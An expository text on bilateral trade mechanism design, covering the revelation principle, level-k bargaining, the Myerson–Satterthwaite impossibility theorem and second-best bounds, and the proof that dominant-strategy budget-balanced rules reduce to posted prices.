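The principle turns one equilibrium of a game into a truthful rule, but a game may have several equilibria. In the split-the-difference game, suppose that every seller with s ≤ 1/2 asks 1/2 and every other seller asks 1, while every buyer with b ≥ 1/2 bids 1/2 and every other buyer bids 0. A seller who asks less than 1/2 only lowers her price, and one who asks more loses the sale, so nobody gains by changing their offer. This equilibrium has the same outcomes as a posted price of 1/2, and a similar equilibrium exists for any other price between 0 and 1. In another equilibrium, all sellers ask 1, all buyers bid 0 and nobody trades. Expected gains are 9/64, or about 0.141, in the equilibrium with the 1/4 gap, 1/8 in the one with trade at 1/2, and zero in the one without trade.

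A direct mechanism may have equilibria besides the truthful one. In one equilibrium of the 1/4-gap rule, sellers with s ≤ 1/2 report 3/8 and the rest report 1, while buyers with b ≥ 1/2 report 5/8 and the rest report 0. Nobody can do better given what the others report. The reports 3/8 and 5/8 are just far enough apart for a sale, and the price is 1/2, so the friend again ends up running a posted price.

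Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that designers can rely on the principle in every environment only if they judge each game by their favourite equilibrium. His proof uses two people who each want to report honestly if the other does and to lie if the other does, so honesty and lying are both equilibria of a direct mechanism. An indirect mechanism can add a message that is always better than lying, but not better than honesty once nobody lies. Honesty is then the only equilibrium.

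Designers can sometimes use payments to remove the bad equilibria. Whitmeyer shows that if the traders have independent private values and payoffs linear in money, a designer who can set payments freely can come as close as they like to any equilibrium payoff with a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is honest. His payment adjustments average zero for a trader who faces honest reports and can be very large otherwise. They generally don't balance for each pair of reports, so they don't help a friend who has to hand Erika exactly what Peter pays. According to Marginal Revolution's *Eric Maskin, Nobel Laureate* (2007), Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava showed in 1991 how to modify the split-the-difference game itself so that all its equilibria are as efficient as the incentive constraints allow.

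### What the friend has to promise and to know

The proof assumes that the friend will do what the rule says. Under the 1/4-gap rule, reports of 0.5 and 0.7 lead to no sale, yet she knows that both traders would gain from a price of 0.6. If the traders expect her to suggest that price anyway, they are not facing the 1/4-gap rule, and honest reports may no longer be best.

The friend also has to know the prior to simulate Bayes–Nash strategies, which is a problem if she wants a single rule for all sorts of items and traders. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, gives the example of eBay, which lets sellers set the terms for each item and takes a percentage fee. If the friend instead picks one trader at random to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, that trader uses what they know about the prior to choose the offer, and the friend doesn't need to know it. Hartline reports that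 every equilibrium of this game achieves at least half of the second-best gains, whatever the prior, while no single direct mechanism that is truthful, individually rational and free of deficits under every prior can guarantee any positive fraction of those gains. He calls the loss from insisting on truthful rules the revelation gap.

The comparison needs some care because the friend could also ask the traders for the prior and check their answers against each other. Hartline sees the success of such schemes as a weakness of the model rather than a reason to use them.

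### Traders who do not play equilibrium

Bayes–Nash equilibrium requires each trader to predict the other's plan correctly, which people may learn to do with experience. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two experiments on the sealed-offer game in which bids and asks over 50 rounds agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's linear equilibrium. Erika, however, is selling only one piano, so she has no earlier rounds to learn from.

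*Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford 2015) replaces equilibrium with the level-k model, in which people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-1 trader assumes the other side's offer is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1 and chooses the best reply. A level-2 trader assumes the other side is level 1, and so on. Crawford cites experiments in which people facing an unfamiliar game mostly behave like the lowest two or three levels.

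In the split-the-difference game with uniform values, a level-1 buyer bids 2b/3 and a level-1 seller asks 2s/3 + 1/3. They trade only if b − s is at least 1/2, and their expected gains are 1/12 (about 0.083). Level-2 traders expect these aggressive offers and concede more. Except at extreme values, the buyer bids 2b/3 + 1/9 and the seller asks 2s/3 + 2/9, so they trade if b − s is at least 1/6. Their expected gains are about 0.15, more than any BIC rule can achieve under the same participation and budget conditions. The average gap between their values when they trade is about 0.44, below the minimum of 1/2 that holds in every equilibrium. Both traders follow the rules and neither loses money, but the bound fails because each wrongly expects level-1 offers from the other.

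Simulation fails for the same reason. Suppose the friend converts the level-1 offers into a direct mechanism, which trades when b − s is at least 1/2. A level-1 buyer now assumes that the seller's report is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The friend turns such reports into asks between 1/3 and 1, so the buyer expects higher asks than in the original game. His best report is therefore b + 1/6, capped at 1, instead of b. In equilibrium, he would hold the same belief about the seller's offers in both games, but a level-1 trader forms a new belief from whatever messages the new game allows.

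The form of a rule therefore matters, even when two rules are equivalent in equilibrium. Under the 1/4-gap rule, a level-1 trader's belief that reports are uniform happens to be correct, so he reports honestly, and so do traders at every higher level. Converting the split-the-difference game into this rule raises the expected gains of level-1 pairs from 0.083 to 0.141 but lowers those of level-2 pairs from 0.15 to 0.141. Crawford also considers a version of the original game that forbids asks below 1/4 and bids above 3/4. Traders in the linear equilibrium never make such offers, but if level-1 traders assume that offers are uniform over the permitted range, the limits lead them to make the equilibrium offers. He knows of no evidence that people form beliefs this way.

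*Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) uses a version of Crawford's example to show that the same rule can lead to different outcomes for two level-1 traders and for two level-2 traders. A designer who cannot observe the traders' levels may want a rule under which honesty is best for all of them. Crawford concludes that, apart from special cases such as uniform values, only fixed or random posted prices achieve this, and that a single fixed price is the best of them. He argues that level-1 traders believe reports are uniform while higher levels expect reports to follow the true distribution, so the rule must be truthful under both beliefs.

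The proof of that conclusion has a gap. It requires a buyer's average payment to be the same under both beliefs, but the averages can differ if his payment varies with the seller's report. For example, Čopič and Ponsatí have a rule under which trade happens at the midpoint with probability b − s, which is equivalent to a random posted price. Suppose we raise the probability of trade slightly for some pairs of values and lower it for others, so that no trader's average probability changes under either belief, and keep the payments the same. Honesty is still best at every level, but the new rule is no longer a posted price. Only posted prices remain if we require truthfulness under every belief (DSIC) along with the participation and budget conditions, but requiring truthfulness under just two beliefs is too weak to ensure this.

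A posted price works for traders of every level because it gives each of them a dominant strategy. With uniform values, the best posted price yields expected gains of 0.125 instead of 0.141, and Crawford considers this a modest loss in exchange for a rule that does not depend on how the traders reason.

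## What Bayesian truth-telling permits, and where it stops

In the uniform example, no BIC rule can produce expected gains above 0.141 unless some trader expects to lose by taking part or an outsider adds money. Myerson and Satterthwaite derived that limit from a general theorem about which trading rules can give traders a reason to report honestly. The theorem uses only the priors and the probability of trade x(s,b), so a designer can test a trading rule before choosing payments.

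### A test for trading rules

Let F_B(b) be the probability that the buyer's value is at most b, and f_B(b) the corresponding density. F_S and f_S are the same for the seller. Both densities are continuous and positive over some interval. The theorem adjusts each trader's value:

- the buyer's virtual value is b − (1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b);
- the seller's virtual cost is s + F_S(s)/f_S(s).

Payments that make a trading rule BIC and interim individually rational, with the seller receiving exactly what the buyer pays, exist if and only if the rule passes two tests. The first is the condition that every BIC rule meets: X_B never falls as b rises, and X_S never rises as s rises. The other test is

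E[ (virtual value − virtual cost) · x(s,b) ] ≥ 0,

where E is the average over both priors.

This inequality comes from adding up payoffs. An honest buyer's expected payoff starts at what the lowest-value buyer gets and grows with b at the rate X_B(b). Averaged over all buyers, the growth is ∫(1 − F_B(t))·X_B(t) dt, because the increase at t benefits every buyer whose value is above t. For sellers it is ∫F_S(t)·X_S(t) dt, because the increase at t benefits those whose value is below t. The traders have only the gains from trade, E[(b − s)·x(s,b)], to share. Subtracting both integrals from those gains gives the left side of the inequality, which is the sum of the expected payoffs of the lowest-value buyer and the highest-value seller. If it is negative, at least one of those two expects to lose and stays out.

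The two corrections measure how much the designer must give up to keep buyers and sellers truthful. Suppose that in the uniform example she raises the probability of trade by 10 percentage points for buyers with values between 0.50 and 0.51. These are 1 percent of all buyers, so she gets 0.001 extra sales on average. Every buyer above 0.51 now gains more by claiming a value in that range, so she has to raise his payoff by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to keep him truthful. Economists call such payoffs information rents. About half of all buyers are above 0.51, so the increase costs her about 0.0005, or 0.5 for each extra sale. This matches the correction (1 − F_B)/f_B at b = 0.5, which makes the buyer's virtual value zero. The correction is zero at b = 1 because no buyer with a higher value could imitate him. Sellers are tempted to claim higher values, so their correction depends on how many sellers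 have lower ones.

With uniform priors, the virtual value is 2b − 1 and the virtual cost is 2s. The inequality then requires 2(b − s) − 1 to be non-negative on average over all sales, which is the earlier bound that b − s must average at least 1/2.

When a rule passes both tests, Myerson and Satterthwaite give payments that support it. Each payment is the sum of a term in b, a term in s and a constant. For the 1/4-gap rule, the payment is (b² − s²)/2 + 7/64 whenever b is at least 1/4 and s is at most 3/4. A seller with s = 0.2 and a buyer with b = 0.8 then trade for 0.41, compared with 0.50 under the formula (s + b)/3 + 1/6. If s = 0.7 and b = 0.3, there is no trade, but the seller pays the buyer 0.09. Both sets of payments support the same trading rule because each trader's average payment for each report is the same.

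### Why some worthwhile trades must fail

If trade happens whenever b exceeds s, a designer could induce truthful reports with threshold prices, under which the buyer pays s and the seller receives b. If s = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the buyer pays 0.2 and the seller receives 0.8. Each gains 0.6, but the sale creates only 0.6 in total, so a third party has to supply the other 0.6.

Threshold prices satisfy DSIC, which is more than BIC requires, so one might hope that some cleverer payments would be cheaper. None are. Under BIC, the trading rule already determines how fast each trader's expected payoff grows with their value, and the threshold prices leave the lowest-value buyer and the highest-value seller with nothing. No other payments can give the traders less on average without driving one of them away. The smallest subsidy that makes first-best trade possible is therefore

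∫ (1 − F_B(t))·F_S(t) dt,

with t running from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. It is positive whenever the two ranges of values overlap. Hence the impossibility theorem: with positive densities on overlapping ranges, no BIC and interim individually rational rule without a subsidy carries out every worthwhile trade.

In the uniform example, the sponsor must provide a subsidy of 1/6, the same as the first-best gain from trade. The two are equal whenever both values have the same range, but the subsidy is a smaller share of the gain if the buyer tends to value the item more. With s uniform on [0,1] and b uniform on [0.5, 1.5], the subsidy is about 0.27 and the first-best gain is 0.52. With s on [0, 0.5] and b on [0.5, 1], no subsidy is needed, since every buyer and seller would accept a posted price of 0.5.

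The participation condition is essential here. Vickrey had already shown that dominant strategies, efficient trade and the absence of a subsidy are incompatible. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet then replaced dominant strategies with Bayesian equilibrium and found efficient rules that need no subsidy, but some traders expect to lose under them. In the uniform example, one such rule is to trade whenever b exceeds s and have the buyer pay the seller 1/4 + (b² − s²)/2, whether or not they trade. A buyer who reports r gets the item with probability r and pays 1/12 + r²/2 on average, so he does best to report his true value. If that value is 0.1, he pays about 0.088 on average for a one-in-ten chance of getting an item worth 0.1 to him. Buyers with values below about 0.41 and sellers with values above about 0.59 would refuse to take part.

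### When each value can take only two levels

The theorem assumes that values are spread over an interval. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each with probability 1/2. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, so a posted price of 2 is fully efficient. If even a small positive density covers the ranges between those values, full efficiency becomes impossible again.

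The problem can still arise when each trader has only two possible values. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, considers a seller who values an item at $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at $20 or $100, again with equal probabilities. Trade is worthwhile unless the seller values the item at $80 and the buyer values it at $20.

When a trader's value has two possible levels, the correction is the gap between them times the probability of the type that might lie, divided by the probability of the type it would imitate. Here the gap is $80 and the ratio of probabilities is 1, so the buyer's virtual value is $100 at the high level and $20 − $80 = −$60 at the low level. The seller's virtual cost is $0 at the low level and $80 + $80 = $160 at the high level.

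| Seller | Buyer | Virtual value − virtual cost | Probability of trade | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $100 | 1 | $50 |
| $0 | $20 | −$60 | 5/6 | $20 |
| $80 | $100 | −$60 | 5/6 | $80 |
| $80 | $20 | −$220 | 0 | none |

If all three worthwhile trades always took place, the third column would sum to −$20 over four equally likely cases, an average shortfall of $5. The sale between the $0 seller and the $100 buyer produces a surplus of $100, which can pay for the other two sales only if they happen with probability 5/6 each. Myerson finds the same 5/6 by working through the incentive constraints directly. The expected gain is then $33.33 out of a possible $35, compared with $30 at the best posted price, $20 or $80.

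The last two columns also show why BIC allows more trade than a posted price. The price moves with both reports, from $20 to $80. An honest $0 seller expects $16.67 if the buyer's value is $20 and gains $50 if it is $100, an average of $33.33. If she claims $80, she gets nothing from the $20 buyer and expects $66.67 from the $100 buyer, which also averages $33.33. Honesty earns her $16.67 more against the $20 buyer and $16.67 less against the $100 buyer, and BIC lets the designer offset the loss with the gain. Myerson notes that the traders must therefore report separately, because a seller who knew the buyer's report would sometimes lie, as under the 1/4-gap rule.

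Initial ownership matters too. If the person whose value is $20 or $100 owned the item and the other person were the potential buyer, trade would be worthwhile only when the owner's value was $20 and the buyer's was $80. A price of $50 would achieve full efficiency. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that, without transaction costs, people would trade their way to an efficient outcome whoever owned what to begin with. Myerson treats the incentive constraints as one source of such costs.

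### The best rule without a subsidy

Since first-best trade is out of reach, the designer can look for the rule with the largest expected gains among those that pass both tests. Myerson and Satterthwaite solve this problem with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which puts a price on each unit of budget shortfall. For a given λ, the best rule trades whenever

(b − s) + λ·(virtual value − virtual cost) ≥ 0.

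At λ = 0 this is the first-best rule, which runs a deficit. As λ rises, the rule drops the trades that add most to the deficit relative to their gains, until at some λ the deficit disappears. The rule at that λ is the second-best if virtual values and virtual costs both rise with the underlying values, as they do for a wide class of priors. Otherwise, the optimal rule gives some groups of neighbouring values the same probability of trade.

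In the uniform example the condition becomes b − s ≥ λ/(1 + 2λ). The budget balances at λ = 1/2, which gives the 1/4 gap. As λ grows without limit, the gap approaches 1/2, which is the profit-maximizing broker's rule.

With a gap of 1/4, trade happens with probability 9/32 (28 percent), although it is worthwhile half the time. Expected gains are 9/64, or 84 percent of the first-best 1/6. The rule prevents 44 percent of the worthwhile trades but loses only 16 percent of the gains, because the prevented trades would have been worth only about 0.12 on average. Welfare is about 0.641, or 96 percent of the first-best level.

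The last trades are also the most expensive to bring about. A subsidy of 0.064 would narrow the gap from 1/4 to 1/8 and raise the gains to 96 percent of first-best. Gaining the remaining 4 percent would take another 0.103 in subsidy.

The second-best rule achieves larger gains than a posted price of 1/2 by allowing some trades that the posted price prevents. For example, a seller with s = 0.1 and a buyer with b = 0.4 do not trade at a posted price of 1/2, but under the 1/4-gap rule they trade at 1/3. In return, the rule gives up some trades that the posted price allows, such as one between s = 0.45 and b = 0.55.

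The second-best rule maximizes the total gain, but it is not the best rule for every trader. In Myerson's example, an $80 seller and a $20 buyer gain nothing under it. If the two lopsided trades instead happen half the time, at prices that give the whole gain to the $80 seller or the $20 buyer, each of them expects $5. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer then each expect $25 instead of $33.33. This rule is also BIC, and no other BIC rule is better for all four.

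### The worst case for the gains from trade

The second-best's share of first-best gains can be smaller under other priors than under the uniform one. Before 2026, theorists knew only that the worst-case share was between 0.317 and 0.736. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that it is exactly one half. The second-best achieves at least half of the first-best gains for any independent priors on non-negative values, as long as the first-best gains are finite, and some priors bring the share arbitrarily close to half.

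The guarantee covers rules that are BIC and interim individually rational and run no deficit on average. Payments may go in either direction and may occur without a trade. Because payments are this flexible, the fraction is the same even if the budget must balance exactly for every pair of reports.

The proof starts from the same multiplier. By linear programming duality, it is enough to find, for every λ, a trading rule whose gains plus λ times its budget surplus are at least half of the first-best gains. The rule can be different for each λ and may run a deficit. Liu and colleagues then use a minimax argument to choose the rule before they know the buyer's prior, which reduces the problem to one inequality for each possible buyer value. They take the buyer values in increasing order. At each one they copy the trade probabilities from the previous value, and if the inequality fails, they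 raise the probability for the lowest-value seller, then the next, until it holds.

In one of their examples, λ is 1 and the seller's value is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A buyer with value 1 trades with a seller whose value is 0 with probability 1/4. That probability rises to 9/16 for a buyer with value 2 and to 31/32 for a buyer with value 3. A buyer with value 4 always trades with a seller whose value is 0, and trades with a seller whose value is 1 with probability 11/32.

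Each increase makes the later inequalities harder to satisfy, because trade with a low-value buyer raises the payoff that every higher-value buyer must receive. Most of the proof shows that the procedure never gets stuck. If it did, there would be a shortest input on which it got stuck, but Liu and colleagues show how to shorten that input so that the procedure still gets stuck, which is a contradiction.

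A prior can be bad for efficiency when the sale that must fund the others is rare. Suppose the seller's value is 0 with probability 1 percent and otherwise 0.9975, while the buyer's value is 1 with probability 1 percent and otherwise 0.0025. Only the sale between 0 and 1 has a virtual value above the virtual cost, and it is very rare. Its virtual surplus can fund the other two efficient sales only two thirds of the time, so the second-best reaches 89 percent of first-best gains. According to *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, the second-best's worst-case share of first-best gains is 8/9 with two values on each side. It falls to 4/5 if the buyer still has two values but the seller can have any number.

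The priors that approach one half have the same structure, with many values on both sides. The seller values the item at exactly 0 with a small probability, the buyer values it at exactly 1 with the same probability, and the rest of each prior is spread between 0 and 1. The surplus from the rare sale between a seller at 0 and a buyer at 1 pays for some sales in which only one trader has an extreme value. No other pairs trade, although many would gain from trading.

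The guarantee improves when the buyer's prior has a monotone hazard rate, meaning that f_B/(1 − F_B) never falls as b rises, so the buyer's correction never grows as his value rises. The uniform prior is one example. With such a prior for the buyer and any prior for the seller, the worst case is about 0.725.

Bei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, gave a different, geometric proof of the one-half guarantee that also covers markets with many buyers and sellers. They also calculated that a subsidy of 1 percent of the first-best gains raises the guarantee from 50 to about 56.6 percent, and a subsidy of 10 percent raises it to about 73.5 percent. A subsidy equal to the first-best gains always makes efficient trade possible, and no smaller fraction is enough for every pair of priors.

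### The worst case for welfare

In the priors that push the gains towards one half, the seller almost always values the item at nearly 1 and the buyer at nearly 0. Trade is hardly ever worthwhile, so losing half of the gains barely affects welfare, and the worst case for welfare must involve different priors. *Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) shows that the second-best always secures at least 0.888 of first-best welfare, and that some priors reach this bound. If the buyer's prior has a monotone hazard rate, the figure is 0.911. As with the gains, the mechanism must satisfy BIC and interim individual rationality and run no expected deficit, and payments are allowed without a trade.

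The proof keeps the seller's average value in the inequality that must hold for every λ. It then breaks an arbitrary pair of priors into layers, each from a family described by three numbers. If the inequality holds for every member of the family, it holds for all priors, so the worst case is the minimum of a function of three variables. Computer calculations with guaranteed error bounds locate that minimum.

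At the minimum, the seller's value is 0 with probability 0.65 and the buyer's is 1 with probability 0.33. The remaining values are spread below 1 for the seller and above 0 for the buyer. The second-best rule always trades when the values are 0 and 1, trades about two thirds of the time when only one trader has their extreme value, and otherwise never trades. The seller's value averages about 0.16, so most of the possible welfare comes from trade. The rule achieves gains from trade of about 0.314 out of 0.374, or 84 percent, about the same share as in the uniform example.

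Both worst-case results let a trader sometimes lose, as long as the trader expects no loss on average beforehand. The second-best rules in the uniform example and in Myerson's don't need this allowance, because nobody ever trades at a loss at the prices given for them. Bei and colleagues note that the fraction of one half may change if traders must never lose after the fact, or if buyers can only pay and sellers can only receive. They leave both cases open.

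## Why dominant strategies leave only a posted price

Under the 1/4-gap rule, the price depends on both reports, which BIC permits and DSIC does not. Under DSIC, the seller's price can depend only on the buyer's report b, because if she could get a higher price from some buyer by reporting a higher value, she would. Likewise, the buyer's price can depend only on the seller's report s. If the seller must receive exactly what the buyer pays, the price can depend on neither report, so it must be constant.

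The argument above contains most of the proof for deterministic rules, but it does not carry over directly to randomized ones. A randomized rule can satisfy DSIC even when its price depends on both reports, and showing that any such rule is equivalent to a lottery over posted prices takes some calculus.

### The theorem

Let s and b each take any value in the same interval, which is [0,1] in the examples. Suppose that a direct mechanism meets three conditions:

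- It is DSIC.
- It is ex post individually rational, so neither trader loses at any pair of values.
- It has exact budget balance, so the seller always receives exactly what the buyer pays.

Then the mechanism is a posted price, or a lottery over posted prices that does not depend on the reports. Conversely, every posted price and every such lottery meets the three conditions.

The conditions apply to each pair of values separately, and none of them involves a prior. The theorem therefore holds whether the two values are independent or correlated. A designer who knows the priors can use them only to choose the price or the lottery. Each trader's possible values must fill an interval, because the proofs change a trader's value gradually from one level to another. If each trader has only a few possible values, other rules can also meet the conditions.

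Hagerty and Rogerson proved the theorem for three classes of rules. Liu and colleagues list these as yes-or-no rules, rules whose trade probability is twice continuously differentiable, and block rules, whose trade probability is constant on each of several rectangles. A rule that mixes smooth stretches with jumps belongs to none of these classes. Čopič and Ponsatí removed the restrictions in 2016. They described a rule by its probability of trade and its average price when trade happens, instead of by expected payments, which suggested a different proof.

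By the theorem, posted prices are "essentially" the only such mechanisms, with some harmless exceptions. A trader whose value equals the price is indifferent, so the rule may settle such ties either way. The rule may also cancel some sales at random, which is the same as sometimes posting a price that nobody accepts. It may charge a different price from the one a lottery would have drawn, as long as the average is the same. *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem "up to null sets", so the rule may also differ from a lottery over posted prices at some pairs of values, provided that these pairs cover no area in the square of all possible pairs.

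It makes no difference whether participation and the budget condition must hold for every outcome of the mechanism's lottery or only on average over it. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* contains a simple conversion from the average version to the stricter one. Suppose that when the seller reports 0.2 and the buyer reports 0.8, the buyer always pays the seller 0.3 and gets the item with probability 0.6. He gains 0.18 on average but loses 0.3 whenever he doesn't get the item. The friend can instead charge him 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 when he gets it and nothing otherwise. If she does the same at every pair of reports, neither trader's average payoff changes for any report, so honesty is still best, and nobody ever loses. No such conversion exists for averages over the other trader's values, as in BIC, because they mix different pairs of reports.

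### Rules that never use chance

If x is always 0 or 1, each trader faces a threshold price, the last value at which they would still trade.

Dobzinski and Shaulker give the usual short proof of the theorem for this case. For fixed b, the seller's payment cannot vary with her report, because otherwise she would choose whichever report paid her most. For fixed s, the buyer's payment likewise cannot vary with his report. Since the two payments are equal, Dobzinski and Shaulker conclude that the price depends on neither value. Yoon (2021) takes the same step in *Robust double auction mechanisms*, and *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (2016) describes the result as "not hard to see".

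The conclusion is correct, but the argument proves slightly less. It shows that two sales have the same price if the seller's value or the buyer's value is the same in both. It doesn't rule out different prices when both values differ.

To see the gap, suppose that Erika's friend splits the market in two. She posts a price of 0.2 if both reports are below 0.5 and a price of 0.8 if both are above 0.5. If one is below and the other above, there is no sale. A sale in one half never has the same seller's value or the same buyer's value as a sale in the other, so the short proof does not exclude these prices.

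The rule is not DSIC, however. A seller with s = 0 and a buyer with b = 1 fall into different halves and don't trade, although their gain from trade would be the largest possible. If the buyer knew the seller's report, he would report 0.4 and buy the item for 0.2. If the seller knew the buyer's report, she would report 0.6 and sell it for 0.8. To keep both honest, the friend would have to let them trade, charge the buyer 0.2 and pay the seller 0.8.

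Choosing other prices for the two halves doesn't solve the problem, as long as the pairs (0, 0.4) and (0.6, 1) both trade. At (0, 0.4), the buyer pays at most 0.4, because otherwise he would lose by trading. At (0.6, 1), the seller receives at least 0.6 for the same reason. At (0, 1), the buyer could report 0.4 instead of 1, so he must get the item at the same price as the buyer with b = 0.4. The seller could likewise report 0.6 instead of 0, so she must receive the same price as the seller with s = 0.6. The buyer therefore pays at most 0.4 while the seller receives at least 0.6, which leaves a deficit of at least 0.2.

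The same comparison works for any two pairs that trade, (s₁, b₁) and (s₂, b₂), labeled so that s₁ is no higher than s₂. The pair (s₁, b₂) must also trade, because the buyer with b₂ already trades with a seller whose value is at least as high. The seller's price there is the sale price at (s₂, b₂), since the buyer's report is the same. The buyer's price is the sale price at (s₁, b₁), since the seller's report is the same. Exact balance makes these prices equal, so both original sales have the same price. Every sale therefore takes place at a single price p.

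We still have to find which pairs trade. Nobody trades at a loss, so every sale has s ≤ p ≤ b. If a seller sometimes sells, the lowest buyer value at which she sells is p, so she trades with every buyer above p. For each of those buyers, the highest seller value at which he buys is also p, so he trades with every seller below p. So a sale takes place whenever s < p < b, as it would if someone posted the price p. A rule under which nobody ever trades corresponds to a price that no trader would accept.

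Di Gregorio, Dütting and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, describe a yes-or-no DSIC rule geometrically, as the region of trading pairs in the unit square, with s on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical. If a pair trades, so does every pair above it or to its left. The buyer pays the height of the region's edge directly below the pair, and the seller receives the horizontal position of the edge directly to its right.

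Under a posted price, the region is a rectangle with opposite corners at (0, 1) and (p, p), so both readings are p from any starting point in it. In the split market, the smallest region that contains all the sales and satisfies the condition on neighbouring pairs is a staircase. Starting from (0, 1), we reach its edge at 0.2 going down and at 0.8 going right.

*Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that starts from the corner (0, 1). This pair must trade if any pair does, and with exact balance it trades at a single price p. If some other pair (s, b) trades, then (0, b) trades too, so b is at least p. The pair (s, 1) also trades, so s is at most p. Every pair that trades therefore satisfies s ≤ p ≤ b.

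### A random price in disguise

A randomized rule can set a price that depends on both reports and still meet all the conditions. For example, under Čopič and Ponsatí's rule, a sale takes place with probability b − s, at a price midway between the two reports.

Suppose the friend instead posts a price drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. Both traders accept if the price lies between s and b, which has probability b − s. The accepted prices are spread evenly over that range, so they average (s + b)/2. For every pair of values, the probability of a sale and the average price are the same as under the midpoint rule, so each trader expects a gain of (b − s)²/2 under either rule.

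With s = 0.2 and b = 0.8, each trader expects a gain of 0.18. If the seller reports 0.4 under the midpoint rule, the probability of a sale falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the price rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and her expected gain falls to 0.16. Under the lottery, this lie amounts to refusing every price between 0.2 and 0.4. Such prices come up with probability 0.2 and would have earned her 0.1 on average, so refusing them lowers her expected gain by 0.02.

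The two versions differ if a trader can see the friend's draw before reporting. To carry out the midpoint rule, the friend might draw a number between 0 and 1 and let the sale go ahead if the number is below the gap between the reports. If the seller knew that the number was 0.1 and that b = 0.8, she would report just under 0.7 and sell for almost 0.75. Under the lottery over posted prices, she gains nothing from knowing the price before she answers. Under the theorem's conditions, whenever honesty is best on average over a mechanism's own lottery, some lottery over posted prices gives every pair of traders the same expected payoffs and makes honesty best for every outcome of the draw.

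Treating the rule as a single random price also shows how much randomness can help with the split market. The friend can toss a coin to set the price at 0.2 or 0.8. The pairs (0, 0.4) and (0.6, 1) then each trade half the time, and the pair (0, 1) always trades. No price is both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6, so the first two pairs' probabilities of trade can add up to at most 1, and the coin toss reaches that limit. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* extends the limit to any number of pairs, provided the intervals between the traders' values don't overlap.

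A rule can also cancel sales for no reason. If we multiply the probability b − s by 1/2 and keep the same price, honesty remains best, but every pair that could gain from trade now gains half as much. The new rule is equivalent to a lottery that half the time posts a price outside the range of values. Čopič and Ponsatí call such lotteries wasteful. They prove that if a lottery is not wasteful, no other rule that meets the three conditions is at least as good for both traders at every pair of values and better at some.

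This criterion doesn't select one price, because different prices can be better for different traders. For example, a seller who values the good at 0.1 and a buyer who values it at 0.5 trade at a price of 0.3 but not at 0.6. A seller who values it at 0.4 and a buyer who values it at 0.9 trade at 0.6 but not at 0.3.

Bargaining can also produce disguised posted prices. Čopič and Ponsatí showed in earlier work that they arise as equilibria of a game in which both traders keep revising their offers to a mediator, who reveals the offers only once they are compatible. Nobody posts a price in this game, but the traders get the same payoffs as they would from a take-it-or-leave-it price drawn at random.

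### The proof for smooth rules

To show that every random rule meeting the conditions is a lottery of this kind, we can begin with what the traders gain. By the payment formulas, an honest buyer's payoff is the integral of x(s,t) over his possible values t from 0 to b. The seller's payoff is the integral of x(t,b) over her possible values t from s to 1. No sale can happen when the seller's value is higher than the buyer's, because no price would suit both, so both integrals need to run only from s to b. Since no money enters or leaves, the two payoffs must add up to the expected gains from trade:

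∫ₛᵇ x(s,t) dt + ∫ₛᵇ x(t,b) dt = (b − s)·x(s,b).

If x satisfies this equation, the payments balance at every pair of values. Few rules do. Suppose that the probability of trade is some power of the gap, x = (b − s)ᵏ. Each integral is then (b − s)ᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1), so honest traders must together receive a share 2/(k + 1) of the gains. The share is 1 only if k = 1. At s = 0.2 and b = 0.8 the amounts are as follows:

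| Probability of trade | Value at this pair | Gains from trade | Owed to the traders | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b − s)² | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.144 | 0.072 |
| b − s | 0.600 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0 |
| √(b − s) | 0.775 | 0.465 | 0.620 | −0.155 |

The square-root rule makes trade fairly likely even when the values are close. This raises the payoff of every trader who could pretend to have such a value, and the gains from trade no longer cover those payoffs. The squared rule rarely lets pairs with close values trade, so money is left over.

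Now suppose that x has continuous second derivatives wherever s is below b. Write x_b for the rate at which x changes as b rises, and differentiate both sides of the equation with respect to b. The first integral contributes x(s,b), which also appears on the right side and cancels. What remains is

x(b,b) + ∫ₛᵇ x_b(t,b) dt = (b − s)·x_b(s,b).

Next, differentiate with respect to s. The term x(b,b) does not depend on s, so it disappears. The integral contributes −x_b(s,b), and the right side gives −x_b(s,b) + (b − s)·x_sb(s,b), where x_sb is the cross-derivative, the rate at which x_b changes with s. After cancelling, we have

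(b − s)·x_sb(s,b) = 0,

so the cross-derivative is zero wherever s is below b.

A zero cross-derivative means that the effect of the buyer's value on the probability of trade does not depend on the seller's value. If b rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the probability of trade rises by the same amount for a seller with s = 0.1 as for one with s = 0.6. A random posted price has this property because the increase is the probability that the price falls between 0.7 and 0.8.

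The only functions with a zero cross-derivative are sums of a function of b and a function of s, so x(s,b) = G(b) + H(s). If we put this back into the original equation, everything cancels except the integral of G(t) + H(t) from s to b, which must therefore be zero for every s and b. That is possible only if H = −G, and so

x(s,b) = G(b) − G(s).

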